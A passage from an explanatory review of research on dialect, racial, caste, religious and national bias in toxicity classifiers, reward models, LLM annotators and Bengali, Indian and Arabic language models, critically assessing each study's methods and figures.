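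Newer tests suggest that the problem has persisted. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six methods on social media posts and interviews, and found that most were biased against AAE expressions even after controlling for grammar and meaning. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular open classifier gave AAE text toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as those it gave standard text.

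Classifiers have improved in some areas. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses HateCheck, a set of English test sentences from 2021. The four systems tested on it handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. One explanation is that their training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

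Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet. A system that recognises little in a language may also flag little, so counting only the harmless posts it wrongly flags could make it appear to treat that language well.

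### The ratings used to tune chatbots

Many developers tune chatbots on comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the chance that a rater prefers A:

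P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If writing an answer in AAE lowered its score by 0.5 and changed nothing else, the reward model would predict that raters choose it only 38% of the time.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models in this way. Five were chatbots tuned directly on preferences, and the researchers calculated their scores from the models' own probabilities. The team took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into AAE using rules for grammar and spelling.

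All 17 models chose the better answer less often when the text was in African American English (AAE). Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

All the reward models also scored the standard version of an answer above the AAE version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot tuned with such a model would learn to answer AAE speakers in the standard variety, whether or not they prefer it.

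The translation is the weak point. Its rules turned "person" into "pussen" and an answer about division into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". A reward model may mark such text down because it looks garbled. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. On these, six models preferred the standard version, nine preferred AAE and two had no significant preference. This test is also imperfect, because the tweets came without prompts, unlike the text reward models normally score. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that artificial AAE makes bias look smaller than it is, because it leaves out features of real AAE. Both criticisms of the translation could be right, since rules can omit real features and also add spellings nobody uses.

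There is better evidence that reward models are less reliable on African American English than that they generally score it lower. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that the direction of their preference depends on the task.

Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in preference data causes part of the drop in accuracy. For the 13 models with public training data, that data had average AAE scores between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE text. This fits their explanation, but they didn't retrain a model with more AAE to test it. The side-by-side format of preference ratings may also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models are more biased when they judge AAE and standard tweets together.

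Reward models may also penalise identity terms. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score more than 7,000 possible answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. They compared the scores with rankings from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of the same items. The volunteers' choices placed "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' scores placed it 6,591st on average.

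Christian and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have taught them to avoid such identity terms. In a related test on one model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing. A model that was simply biased against Jews would presumably have scored the word higher as an answer to the second question. The pattern looks more like the one Dixon and colleagues found, in which a word is penalised whatever the sentence means. But the volunteers aren't representative, and a few terms are too little evidence to settle the cause.

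### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models instead of paid people to label text. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models available in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 211 short introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." He then used the models to answer 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. He collected about 4 million answers and compared those for White-associated names with those for Black-, Asian-, Hispanic- and Arab-associated names.

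Names had small effects. The models labelled people with Black-associated names self-disciplined 6.0 percentage points less often than people with White-associated names, and aggressive 1.2 points more often. They labelled people with Asian-associated names intelligent 4.3 points more often but confident 3.6 points less often. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group were statistically significant.

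Törnberg puts more weight on how often the models agreed. For example, 18 of the 19 rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive. That would be very unlikely if each model were an independent coin toss, but all the models were given the same names, so a quirk in the list could push them all in one direction. The list has several such quirks. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older generation than Madison on the White list, and the Arab men's names include Rajesh, which is Indian. Törnberg also chose the names partly by their position in a language model's embeddings, so the sample favours names that such models already associate with a group.

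On one question, whether a person was hireable, the models favoured minority applicants. They rated people with Arab-associated names as hireable 7.6 points more often than those with White-associated names, and people with Black-associated names 3.1 points more often. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite among human employers. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected for bias in hiring because auditors often test for it, but he could not check this without access to the models' training.

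Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in both the standard variety and AAE, keeping the content the same. These are the average differences across the 19 models.

| Judgment | Change when the text is in AAE (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 |
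| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 |

The largest gaps, in ratings for professional tone, are the hardest to interpret. Many people use "professional tone" to mean the standard variety, so a model's ratings may accurately reflect a social convention, however unfair it is. That explanation doesn't apply to intelligence or toxicity, because the two versions made the same points. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because they are based on only 35 pairs of texts, all written for the experiment. The table also doesn't show that dialect matters more than names in general, because the dialect versions changed many words and the name versions changed only one.

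### How the ratings could return to training data

Törnberg warns that labels from language models can build these biases into datasets. Some developers already filter training data with toxicity classifiers, and the FineWeb-Edu filter learned from Llama 3's ratings of how educational web pages are. If the rating model gives AAE lower ratings, a filter trained on those ratings would probably remove more AAE, and the next model would learn from what remained.

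This chain is an inference, because none of these studies followed a biased rating through a filter and a corpus into a new model. FineWeb-Edu has the smallest share of AAE in the comparison by Deas and colleagues, but it also excludes most informal writing, so the low share doesn't prove that Llama 3 penalised the dialect.

Suppose a language model flags 5% of texts in the standard variety as toxic and, with the 9-point gap that Törnberg measured, 14% of equivalent texts in AAE. Removing every flagged text would keep 95% of the first group and 86% of the second, which would reduce AAE's share of the corpus by roughly a tenth. The C4 blocklist reduced it by about a third. Törnberg measured the gap on hostile messages, so it may be smaller for ordinary web pages. A filter based on how educated the writer sounds could reduce AAE's share far more.

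The loss of AAE wouldn't necessarily grow with each generation of models, because developers who filter a fresh copy of the web each time start again with all the AAE it contains. AAE's share would keep falling only if each new rating model penalised it more than the last, or if developers replaced more of the web text with text from models that rarely produce AAE.

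## How do Indian and Bengali texts signal caste, religion, region and nation?

In India and Bangladesh, a surname or the word someone uses for "sister" or "water" can suggest their caste, religion or nationality. Researchers have few tools for measuring these clues because there are no large public tables linking Indian names to social groups and no authoritative list of those groups. Studies since 2022 have found Indian stereotypes in corpora and models, and most of the Bengali sentiment models tested so far give different scores to sentences that differ only in the religion or nationality they indicate. The evidence is best for English and Hindi. In other Indian languages, the effects are often weak or reversed, and a weak effect may only mean that a model doesn't understand the language.

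### Why a list of castes is hard to write

Caste is an inherited rank that families preserve mainly by marrying within their own caste. The traditional order has four classes: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). According to *Sima Alunty*, a study of AI matchmaking by Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", rank below all four.

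*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, and that caste is also common among Indians who aren't Hindu. The government's affirmative action programmes group people into Scheduled Castes (SC), which include Dalits; Scheduled Tribes (ST), which are communities outside the caste system; and Other Backward Classes (OBC), which are middle castes that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes. A search for "Dalit" or "Brahmin" will miss many mentions of caste, because a writer may use the name of a local caste or just a surname.

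Bhatt and colleagues published their study in 2022 while at Google Research, and it is the main source on India for most of the early work. They treat region and caste as axes of disparity specific to India. Other axes, such as religion and gender, exist everywhere but take different forms in India. Christians, for example, are a majority in many Western countries but only 2.3% of Indians. Bhatt and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis of Indian newspapers, which found that coverage of lower castes focused heavily on prejudice, violence and conflict.

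### Swapping groups, names and grammar

Bhatt and colleagues first tested a popular sentiment model, which scores how positive a text is. They took sentences that mention Indian groups from IndicCorp-en, a corpus of 54 million English sentences from Indian news and magazines. They then replaced each group's name with others, turning "Gujarati people love food" into "Kashmiri people love food", and recorded how the score changed. They used 357 sentences for region, 1,050 for caste and 1,200 for religion.

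The terms for Mizoram and Telangana lowered the score more than most, while those for Rajasthan and Gujarat raised it. Among the caste terms, "OBC" and "Dalit" clearly lowered it. Among the religion terms, "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the score, and "Jain" and "Christian" raised it.

Every term went into the same sentences, so differences in topic can't explain these results, though it is less clear what they mean. Hindus are the majority in India, so the scores don't simply follow social status. In the model's training text, "Hindu" and "Muslim" may both appear often in passages about conflict between them. "OBC" is an official abbreviation that may be rare in training text that comes mostly from outside India.

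For the second test, the researchers took 300 Indian first names, such as Rahul and Pooja, from Wikipedia's category pages and compared them with 300 American names, such as John and Mary. They put each name into sentences with a gap and counted how many of the words a model suggested for the gap were significantly associated with one gender. They tested multilingual BERT (mBERT) and MuRIL, which has the same architecture but which Google trained on more text from India.

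MuRIL appeared less biased than mBERT when tested with American names, but testing with Indian names uncovered more gendered associations in MuRIL than testing with American names had. The measure counts every gendered association, whether or not it is a stereotype. A model that doesn't know Pooja is usually a woman's name can't treat it as one, so MuRIL may score higher partly because it recognises Indian names better.

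For dialect, the team used 266 sentences containing 22 features of Indian English, each paired with a version that lacked the feature. The sentiment scores changed, but in no consistent direction. "My father, he works for a solar company" scored higher than the version without "he", but sentences like "I was there yesterday only" scored lower. In Indian English, "only" can stress the word before it, but elsewhere it often means "merely", which may explain the lower scores.

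The test has about 12 sentences per feature, too few to reveal much about any one feature. It also compares Indian English with Western English. To study caste or region within India, researchers would need to know which groups use which features, and Bhatt and colleagues found no resource that records this.

### Which stereotypes do Indians recognise?

Bhatt and colleagues also built a list of stereotypes by pairing identity terms for region and religion with words for jobs, behaviour, food, clothing and other topics. One such pair was "Bihari" and "labourer". The full list was too long to rate, so they kept only pairs whose terms appeared together in at least one sentence of IndicCorp-en. They also dropped words that appeared with every group. This left 2,556 pairs for region and 1,296 for religion.

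Six Indian annotators judged whether society widely holds each stereotype, regardless of whether they believed it themselves. Three annotators rated each pair. Pairs that at least two of them called stereotypes went to a second round with more annotators.

| Annotators who called the pair a stereotype | Region pairs | Religion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,083 | 692 |
| One | 387 | 375 |
| Two | 71 | 177 |
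| Three or more | 15 | 52 |

Few pairs had wide support. A pair needed two votes as a stereotype to reach the second round, so the 71 region pairs and 177 religion pairs with exactly two votes gained none from the later annotators. These made up about four in five of the pairs that reached the second round. The annotators' backgrounds may be one reason. Two came from the North East, two from central India, one from the west and one from the south, so the group had nobody from the north or east to judge stereotypes about Punjabis or Bengalis.

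The researchers then counted how often each pair appeared in the same sentence in IndicCorp-en and in 174 million sentences from Wikipedia. Pairs that no annotator called stereotypes had the lowest average counts, and the averages rose with the number of annotators who recognised the stereotype. The pattern was similar with nPMI, which adjusts for how common each word is.

Every pair appears in IndicCorp-en by design, so the counts from that corpus can't show how many Indian stereotypes are missing from it. This requirement doesn't explain the upward trend, though, because it also applied to pairs that aren't stereotypes. The Wikipedia result is more convincing because the team didn't use Wikipedia to choose the pairs.

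Some of the most widely recognised pairs are also close to definitions. A "pandit" is a Hindu scholar or priest, and "missionary" usually refers to Christians, so one would expect these pairs in any corpus. Others, such as "Muslim" and "terrorist", are plainly harmful. With only 15 region pairs in the top group, a few pairs of either kind could determine the average.

The researchers tested models with sentences such as "Biharis are most likely to work as", followed by a gap, and checked whether the stereotypical word was among the model's five most likely answers. In general, both mBERT and MuRIL were more likely to produce a pair if more annotators had recognised it, and MuRIL produced more stereotypes than mBERT. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that MuRIL learned them from its Indian training text. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain the model on different text to check.

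Their list doesn't cover caste. They tried to collect ratings for it, but the results were unreliable, possibly because the annotators knew too little about the lives of marginalised castes.

### Adding caste and Hindi

Two years later, Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) produced *IndiBias*, a test that includes caste. They started with CrowS-Pairs, an American set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other, and kept 542 pairs that suited India or that they could adapt. For example, they changed a construction worker "from rural Kentucky" to one "from a slum" and replaced personal names with the most common Indian ones. They dropped the pairs about race and religion, which mostly concerned groups or prejudices that matter less in India.

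For caste and religion, they asked ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, for ten positive and ten negative traits of each group. They kept the traits that at least two of three annotators recognised as stereotypes. Language models then drafted sentences from these traits, and people checked and edited the drafts. This added 258 sentence pairs, fewer than 100 of them about caste. The finished set has 800 pairs in English and the same 800 in Hindi.

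A chatbot can generate stereotypes that don't appear in a particular news corpus, which avoids one weakness of the 2022 study. But the test can include only stereotypes that the chatbot already associates with a group, so models trained on similar text may look more biased on this test than on stereotypes collected from people. The caste terms are also broad. The list includes "SC/ST", which combines Dalits with tribal communities, but not "Dalit".

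Sahoo and colleagues warn that stereotypes can reverse from one state to another. In their example, people may see women in traditional dress as conservative in Rajasthan but as cultural ambassadors in West Bengal. A single national list of stereotypes can't capture such differences.

### Do the findings hold outside Hindi?

Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, tested whether biases that earlier researchers had found in Hindi also appear in English, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi and Urdu. They used WEAT, the word-embedding test from Caliskan and colleagues, and included surnames in some word lists.

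The Hindi results showed a clear religious bias in the expected direction, linking negative adjectives with Muslims. The effect size was 0.97 for words that name a religion and 1.41 for surnames. Most tests in the other languages found no significant effect, and a few found a significant one in the opposite direction: −1.18 for religion in Bengali, −1.22 for caste in Punjabi and −1.11 for caste in Urdu.

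The Bengali reversal makes some sense because most Bengali speakers are Muslim, but chance may have produced several of these results. The table of significant findings lists eight results from six kinds of test, and the researchers counted effects at the 5% level in each direction. If they ran all six tests in all seven languages, about four of the 42 would appear significant even with no real bias. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves call WEAT "an inconsistent metric".

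A lack of measured bias is also hard to interpret if the model barely knows the language. Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *AmchiBias*, dealt with this problem in a study of Konkani, the official language of the state of Goa. They used GPT-4o-mini to suggest stereotypes about 37 Goan groups, including local castes, fishermen, landlords and people who have returned from jobs in the Gulf, and three Goans checked the suggestions. They then wrote 313 pairs of sentences in English and Konkani, differing only in the group named, and counted how often five models assigned the stereotypical version a higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

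As a second test, they wrote a meaningless sentence for each pair and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the meaningful one. A model that understands the language should score close to 100%, and one that doesn't should score about 50%.

| Model | Stereotype preferred, English | Stereotype preferred, Konkani | Meaningful sentence preferred, Konkani |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.4% | 50.5% | 43.5% |
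| XLM-RoBERTa | 61.0% | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 62.3% | 50.2% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 62.3% | 49.2% | 91.4% |

With 313 pairs, chance alone can move a score by five or six percentage points, so none of the Konkani results in the third column shows a preference for stereotypes. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa show none because they couldn't distinguish meaningful Konkani sentences from meaningless ones (last column), so their scores don't measure bias.

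IndicBERT-v2 handled the Konkani sentences well but still showed no overall preference. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that it can process the language but lacks knowledge of Goan society. The English results support this. MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 scored 16 and 20 points higher on groups known across India, such as Hindus and Catholics, than on groups known mainly in Goa, such as Tarvottis (seafarers) and Mundkars (tenants). The models seem to have learned stereotypes about India in general and applied them to Goa.

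Other explanations are possible. The team wrote the sentences in English and corrected a machine translation into Konkani, so the Konkani sentences may not resemble the way Goans express these stereotypes. Recognising a meaningless sentence also takes less skill than understanding a remark about a local caste. IndicBERT-v1's tokenizer dropped vowels from some Konkani names, leaving only fragments of "Nustekar" (fisherman), for example, which may explain that model's result.

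### Caste in generated stories

Later studies of caste have mostly tested chatbots. Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They chose these events because the rituals usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Half the prompts asked for the characters' caste. They then compared the groups in the stories with each state's population.

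With the simplest prompts, General castes were heavily over-represented. In stories about births, their share exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were also over-represented in all four states and for all three rituals.

The researchers next supplied the earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This changed which castes appeared, but unpredictably. In some cases, General castes became under-represented, while in Uttar Pradesh they remained well above their share. The religions in the stories barely changed except in Odisha, where more stories featured tribal communities. Many of these called the people "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha's stories also had the most invented caste names (18.2%).

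India's 2011 census counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not Other Backward Classes, so the true share of General castes is less certain than the exact percentages make it seem. This uncertainty is probably too small to explain a gap of 54 points. The word "ritual" in the prompts may also have steered the model towards Hindu ceremonies.

The wedding stories had an unexpected feature. A 2012 survey found that only about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote about many more. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may choose the bride's caste and the groom's separately. If so, the expected share of mixed marriages is:

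sum over groups of p × (1 − p)

where p is each group's share. If General castes were 30% of the people, OBCs 45% and Scheduled Castes 25%, this would be 0.210 + 0.248 + 0.188, or about 65%. The rates in the stories were broadly consistent with this explanation. A model could therefore represent each caste in proportion and still describe a society that doesn't exist.

Seth and colleagues argue that models have a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which a group that is only somewhat more common in the training text dominates the output. Muslims are about 14% of Indians and appear in plenty of online text, so a model that copied the proportions in its training data should write about them fairly often. But OpenAI hasn't published that data, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the stories about Indian weddings in it involve Muslims. The tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot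 may also make its stories more alike. The study shows that the output is skewed, but not how much of the skew was already in the training text.

### Caste in matchmaking

Naik and colleagues tested whether models rank castes when they judge possible marriages. They took 200 anonymised profiles from Shaadi.com, a large Indian matrimonial site, and made 25 versions of each by combining five castes with five income levels. Everything else in the profiles stayed the same. They then asked five models to take the viewpoint of a 25-year-old of a given caste and rate each of the 5,000 versions from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability.

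The models gave the highest ratings to people of the same caste as the person whose viewpoint they took, on average up to about 30% higher than to people of another caste. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits received an additional penalty. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-5-nano took the viewpoint of a Dalit man, it gave Shudra women an average of 5.65 and Brahmin women 4.63. Ratings differed most by caste in Google's Gemini. BharatGPT, which its developers trained for Indian languages and settings, also gave Dalits lower ratings. Alibaba's Qwen showed little difference between castes, but it was a very small model and may not have responded much to anything in the profiles.

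The prompts partly invite these results. They describe the person as "open to love" but from "a traditional family", and one of the ratings is for how well family and friends would accept the match. A model that predicts disapproval of a marriage between a Brahmin and a Dalit may be describing Indian society accurately. A matchmaking service that used such ratings would still steer people towards their own caste. Leaving the family out of the prompt could show whether a model ranks castes without being asked about tradition.

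This study stated each person's caste explicitly, as real matrimonial profiles often do. In most other text, readers have to infer caste from a surname or a village, and a model may respond differently to those clues than to a stated caste.

### How a Bengali sentence reveals religion and nation

Caste is the main difficulty in Indian texts, but researchers working on Bengali have concentrated on religion and nationality. More than 260 million people speak Bengali. About 57% of Bengalis are Bangladeshi and 34% Indian, and about 70% are Muslim and 28% Hindu, according to *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025). Britain divided Bengal along religious lines when it left in 1947. The Hindu-majority west joined India, and the east joined Pakistan and became Bangladesh in 1971.

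Bengali pronouns and verbs don't show gender, but names and kinship terms usually do, and often show religion too. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) describes several clues to religion. Hindus tend to call an elder sister "didi" and Muslims "apa". Hindu names often come from demigods and legends, and Muslim names from prophets, caliphs and Mughal emperors. Hindus also use more words derived from Sanskrit, and Muslims more from Persian and Arabic.

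The two main Bengali dialects indicate region. Ghoti comes from West Bengal in India, and Bangal from what is now Bangladesh. Ghoti became the standard in print because the upper-caste Hindu landlords who spoke it had the most influence when printing presses arrived. People came to associate Bangal with farmers, refugees, Muslims and lower-caste Hindus. Many of those refugees settled in India, so the dialect is only a rough guide to a speaker's nationality.

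The same researchers' standard example is the word for water, which Bangladeshis usually call "pani" and Indian Bengalis "jol". The background sections of Das and colleagues' 2024 and 2025 papers swap the two words, while the results sections have them right. Swapped labels in the data would reverse the results that depend on them, but the mistake was probably only in the writing. One model in the 2025 study scored "Water is an important element of the environment" at 0.98 out of 1 with "pani" and 0.11 with "jol", and the paper lists that model as favouring Bangladeshis, which fits the correct labels.

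"Pani" and "jol" also divide Bengalis by religion, since many Muslims in West Bengal say "pani" and many Hindus in Bangladesh say "jol". A model's preference for one word could therefore reflect learned associations with either nation or religion.

### A test set of paired sentences

Both audits use the Bengali Identity Bias Evaluation Dataset (BIBED), which Das and others built earlier. Some of its sentences come from Wikipedia, Bangladesh's national encyclopedia, classic literature, Bangladeshi laws and Human Rights Watch, and others come from templates. In most pairs, the sentences differ only in the group mentioned or a word associated with it.

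| What the sentences signal | Group named outright | Group implied by names or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25,396 pairs | 1,200 unpaired sentences |
| Religion | 11,724 pairs | 1,200 unpaired sentences |
| Nationality | 13,528 pairs | 8,834 pairs |

The results for religion therefore depend mostly on the words "Hindu" and "Muslim", and only slightly on names and kinship terms. The nationality pairs are more balanced, since about 40% of them use everyday words such as "pani" and "jol".

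The sources also lean towards Bangladesh. If a sentence comes from a Bangladeshi law, the version about India is artificial and may be false. A model might score such sentences lower because they are unusual, not because they mention Indians. A separate analysis of sentences originally about India would help to check this.

### Thirteen sentiment tools

For their 2024 audit, Das and colleagues searched two public software collections and found 13 working tools that score the sentiment of Bengali text. Companies can use such tools to help moderate online comments, so a lower score for one group's language could affect how that group's comments are treated.

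The tools rarely agreed. Of the 78 pairs of tools, fewer than three on average gave statistically similar scores to sentences about the same group. Four tools favoured male identities and five favoured female ones, while four favoured Hindus and five favoured Muslims. The split by nationality was much less even, with ten tools favouring Bangladeshis and two favouring Indians.

A single pair can be misleading. In one of their examples, a tool scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at almost 0 with the Hindu word "didi" and at 0.99 with the Muslim word "apa", although it gave lower scores to Muslims across the whole dataset. The tool may have scored kinship terms differently from the word "Muslim", or "didi" may have had an unusual effect in that sentence.

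The audit also found that the tools gave lower scores to sentences that name a nationality than to those that only imply it. This comparison is weak because the two kinds of sentence cover different topics. One example is about a Bangladeshi romantic comedy and the other is about freezing water. A fair comparison would need sentences on the same topic, some with "Bangladeshi" and others with "pani".

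### Nineteen datasets and 38 models

In the next audit, Das and colleagues looked for the source of these differences. They collected 19 public datasets of Bengali text with sentiment labels, mostly from social media, news and shopping sites. They fine-tuned two models on each dataset: mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali. They then tested the 38 resulting models on BIBED.

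| Axis | Higher scores for | Higher scores for | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male: 23 models (61%) | Female: 9 (24%) | 6 |
| Religion | Muslim: 23 (61%) | Hindu: 9 (24%) | 6 |
| Nationality | Bangladeshi: 19 (50%) | Indian: 10 (26%) | 9 |

The fine-tuning data alone didn't determine which group a model favoured. On each axis, four of the 19 datasets led mBERT and BanglaBERT to favour opposite groups. For instance, one dataset led mBERT to favour Indians and BanglaBERT to favour Bangladeshis. However, the researchers appear to have trained each combination only once, and retraining the same model from a different random starting point might also reverse a small difference.

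BanglaBERT showed no consistent difference between groups in 15 of its 57 results, compared with 6 of 57 for mBERT. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that a model made for Bengali is easier to adapt without bias. The result is encouraging, but BanglaBERT still favoured one group in most cases, and repeated training runs would better show how reliable the gap is.

The percentages in the table show how many models favoured each group, but not by how much. With more than 10,000 pairs per axis, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The paper also reports a measure of size, with values as high as 180. These are presumably totals, since the average difference between two scores from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. If each is a total over a tenth of the religion pairs, or about 1,170, the typical difference would be around 0.03 and the largest about 0.15.

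When the researchers compared only the labels "positive" and "negative", they found differences in far fewer models (24% for gender, 24% for nationality and 32% for religion). They recommend using scores because these reveal more bias. But anyone who uses only the labels, such as a moderator who hides negative comments, would notice only differences large enough to change a label. The researchers' label test may have missed some of these differences because it ignores which sentences are paired. Counting how often the label changes within a pair would be a better measure.

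Das and colleagues also tested whether datasets favour their developers' own groups. They found no significant link between the direction of bias and the backgrounds reported by the developers of 12 datasets. The test was very unlikely to find one, because all 12 datasets appear to have come from Bangladeshi developers, and none from Hindus, which left no comparison group. The 2024 audit also found no significant link, but it had developer details for seven tools, only one of them from India. Whether Indian or Hindu developers would produce different datasets remains unknown.

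## What changes when the corpus is Arabic or Chinese?

Arabic has no capital letters, and many Arabic names are also everyday words, so counting a name in a corpus can greatly overstate how often the corpus mentions people with that name. Chinese has two scripts that roughly indicate where a writer comes from, but software can convert one into the other, though regional vocabulary often survives. Tests in both languages show that models handle some regional varieties better than others. Few studies have counted those varieties in training text, so researchers mostly infer the link between these differences and the corpus.

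### When a name is also a word

In English, a capital letter helps to separate the name "Mark" from the verb "mark". Arabic has no capital letters, so readers have to rely on context. The polysemous word "makloube", for instance, is the name of a popular dish and also means "flipped". Western names spelled in Arabic letters are seldom ambiguous in this way, because most of them have no other meaning in Arabic.

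In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) studied how this affects models. They compiled CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 names of people, places, dishes, sports clubs and other things from Arab and Western cultures, in both Arabic and English. They inserted the names into Arabic posts from X and English translations of the same posts, then asked models to pick out the name. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.3 70B succeeded.

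| Kind of name | Arabic text, Arab names | Arabic text, Western names | English text, Arab names | English text, Western names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Men's names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

In Arabic, the model was about 15 percentage points worse on Arab places than on Western ones, and 14 points worse on Arab women's names. For men's names, the gap was less than one point. Two other large models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8.5 and 11.1 points for women's names but only 1.2 and 2.8 for men's. Double meanings alone probably can't explain why the gap is larger for women's names, since many Arab men's names are also ordinary words (Karim means "generous").

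The English results show that the model can recognise these names as names. They don't prove that the gap disappears in English, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap.

### Why the most frequent names can be hard to recognise

The developers of these models haven't published their training data, so Naous and Xu estimated each name's frequency from mC4, a multilingual version of the C4 corpus. The Arabic part of mC4 has 960 million lines.

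Models did poorly on many Arab names that appeared fewer than ten times and best on those that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Accuracy fell for names that appeared more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English. Naous and Xu found that many of these very frequent names were also Arabic words with other meanings.

They tested this explanation on places. For each Arab country, they took the 100 places that appear most often in mC4 and checked in a dictionary whether each name had other meanings. Models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on names that did, while most models came close to 90% on the rest. Scores were lower for countries with more of these ambiguous names, in some cases between 40% and 60%. Llama did best on the Comoros, where place names come from the Comorian language and rarely match an Arabic word.

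For personal names, the evidence is less direct. Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent names in each language, sampled 1,000 sentences for each name, and used software to label the name's part of speech. They measured the variety with entropy, which is 0 if a word is always the same part of speech and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. It was 0.80 bits for the Arabic names, compared with 0.10 for English names with capitals and 0.27 without. The Arabic names were often used as adjectives or verbs. Part of the difference may come from the software, since each language needed its own program. Nobody tested whether the names with the most varied uses were the ones models missed.

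Arabic also shares its script with Persian, Urdu, Pashto and other languages, and multilingual models learn from all of them together. The Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like a Persian word that Naous and Xu translate as "weight". The more often the name of an Arab place or dish appeared in the mC4 text of these other languages, the worse models recognised it in Arabic. Personal names were less affected, perhaps because Persian and Urdu speakers use many of them too.

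Tokenization makes the problem worse. In English-centred data, a single-token name is usually a common name that the model has seen often. In Arabic, it may be a common word that is also a name. On the names of Arab places, models did worst when the name was a single token, especially if it had another meaning, and better when it was split into several. The drop was most obvious in ARBERT, an Arabic-only model with a very large vocabulary of 93,000 tokens.

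Naous and Xu suggest that large vocabularies turn more everyday words into single tokens, so the model starts from the same representation whether or not the word is used as a name. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on one-token names, but the models also differ in size, training data and design. Retraining one model with several vocabularies would be a better test.

### How a raw count misleads

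A search for a name counts every use of the word, including those that don't refer to a person. Suppose an Arab woman's name appears 2 million times in a corpus but refers to a person in only 2% of cases, or 40,000 times. A Western name might appear 100,000 times and refer to a person in 95% of cases, or 95,000 times. The raw count makes the Arab name look 20 times as well represented, although it refers to a person less than half as often. The model also has to learn that the word can be a person's name from data in which 98% of its uses mean something else.

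A researcher who compared groups by raw counts could therefore conclude that Arab names are plentiful and look elsewhere for the cause of a model's errors. Reading a random sample of sentences can correct the count, but the most ambiguous names need a large sample. When only 2% of the sentences contain real mentions of a name, a sample of 200 would include about four.

Western names can be ambiguous in the same way, though less often. Naous and Xu point out that in Arabic script, "Ben" can also mean "son of" or ground coffee, and "Yvonne" can look the same as "iPhone".

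### Standard Arabic and the spoken dialects

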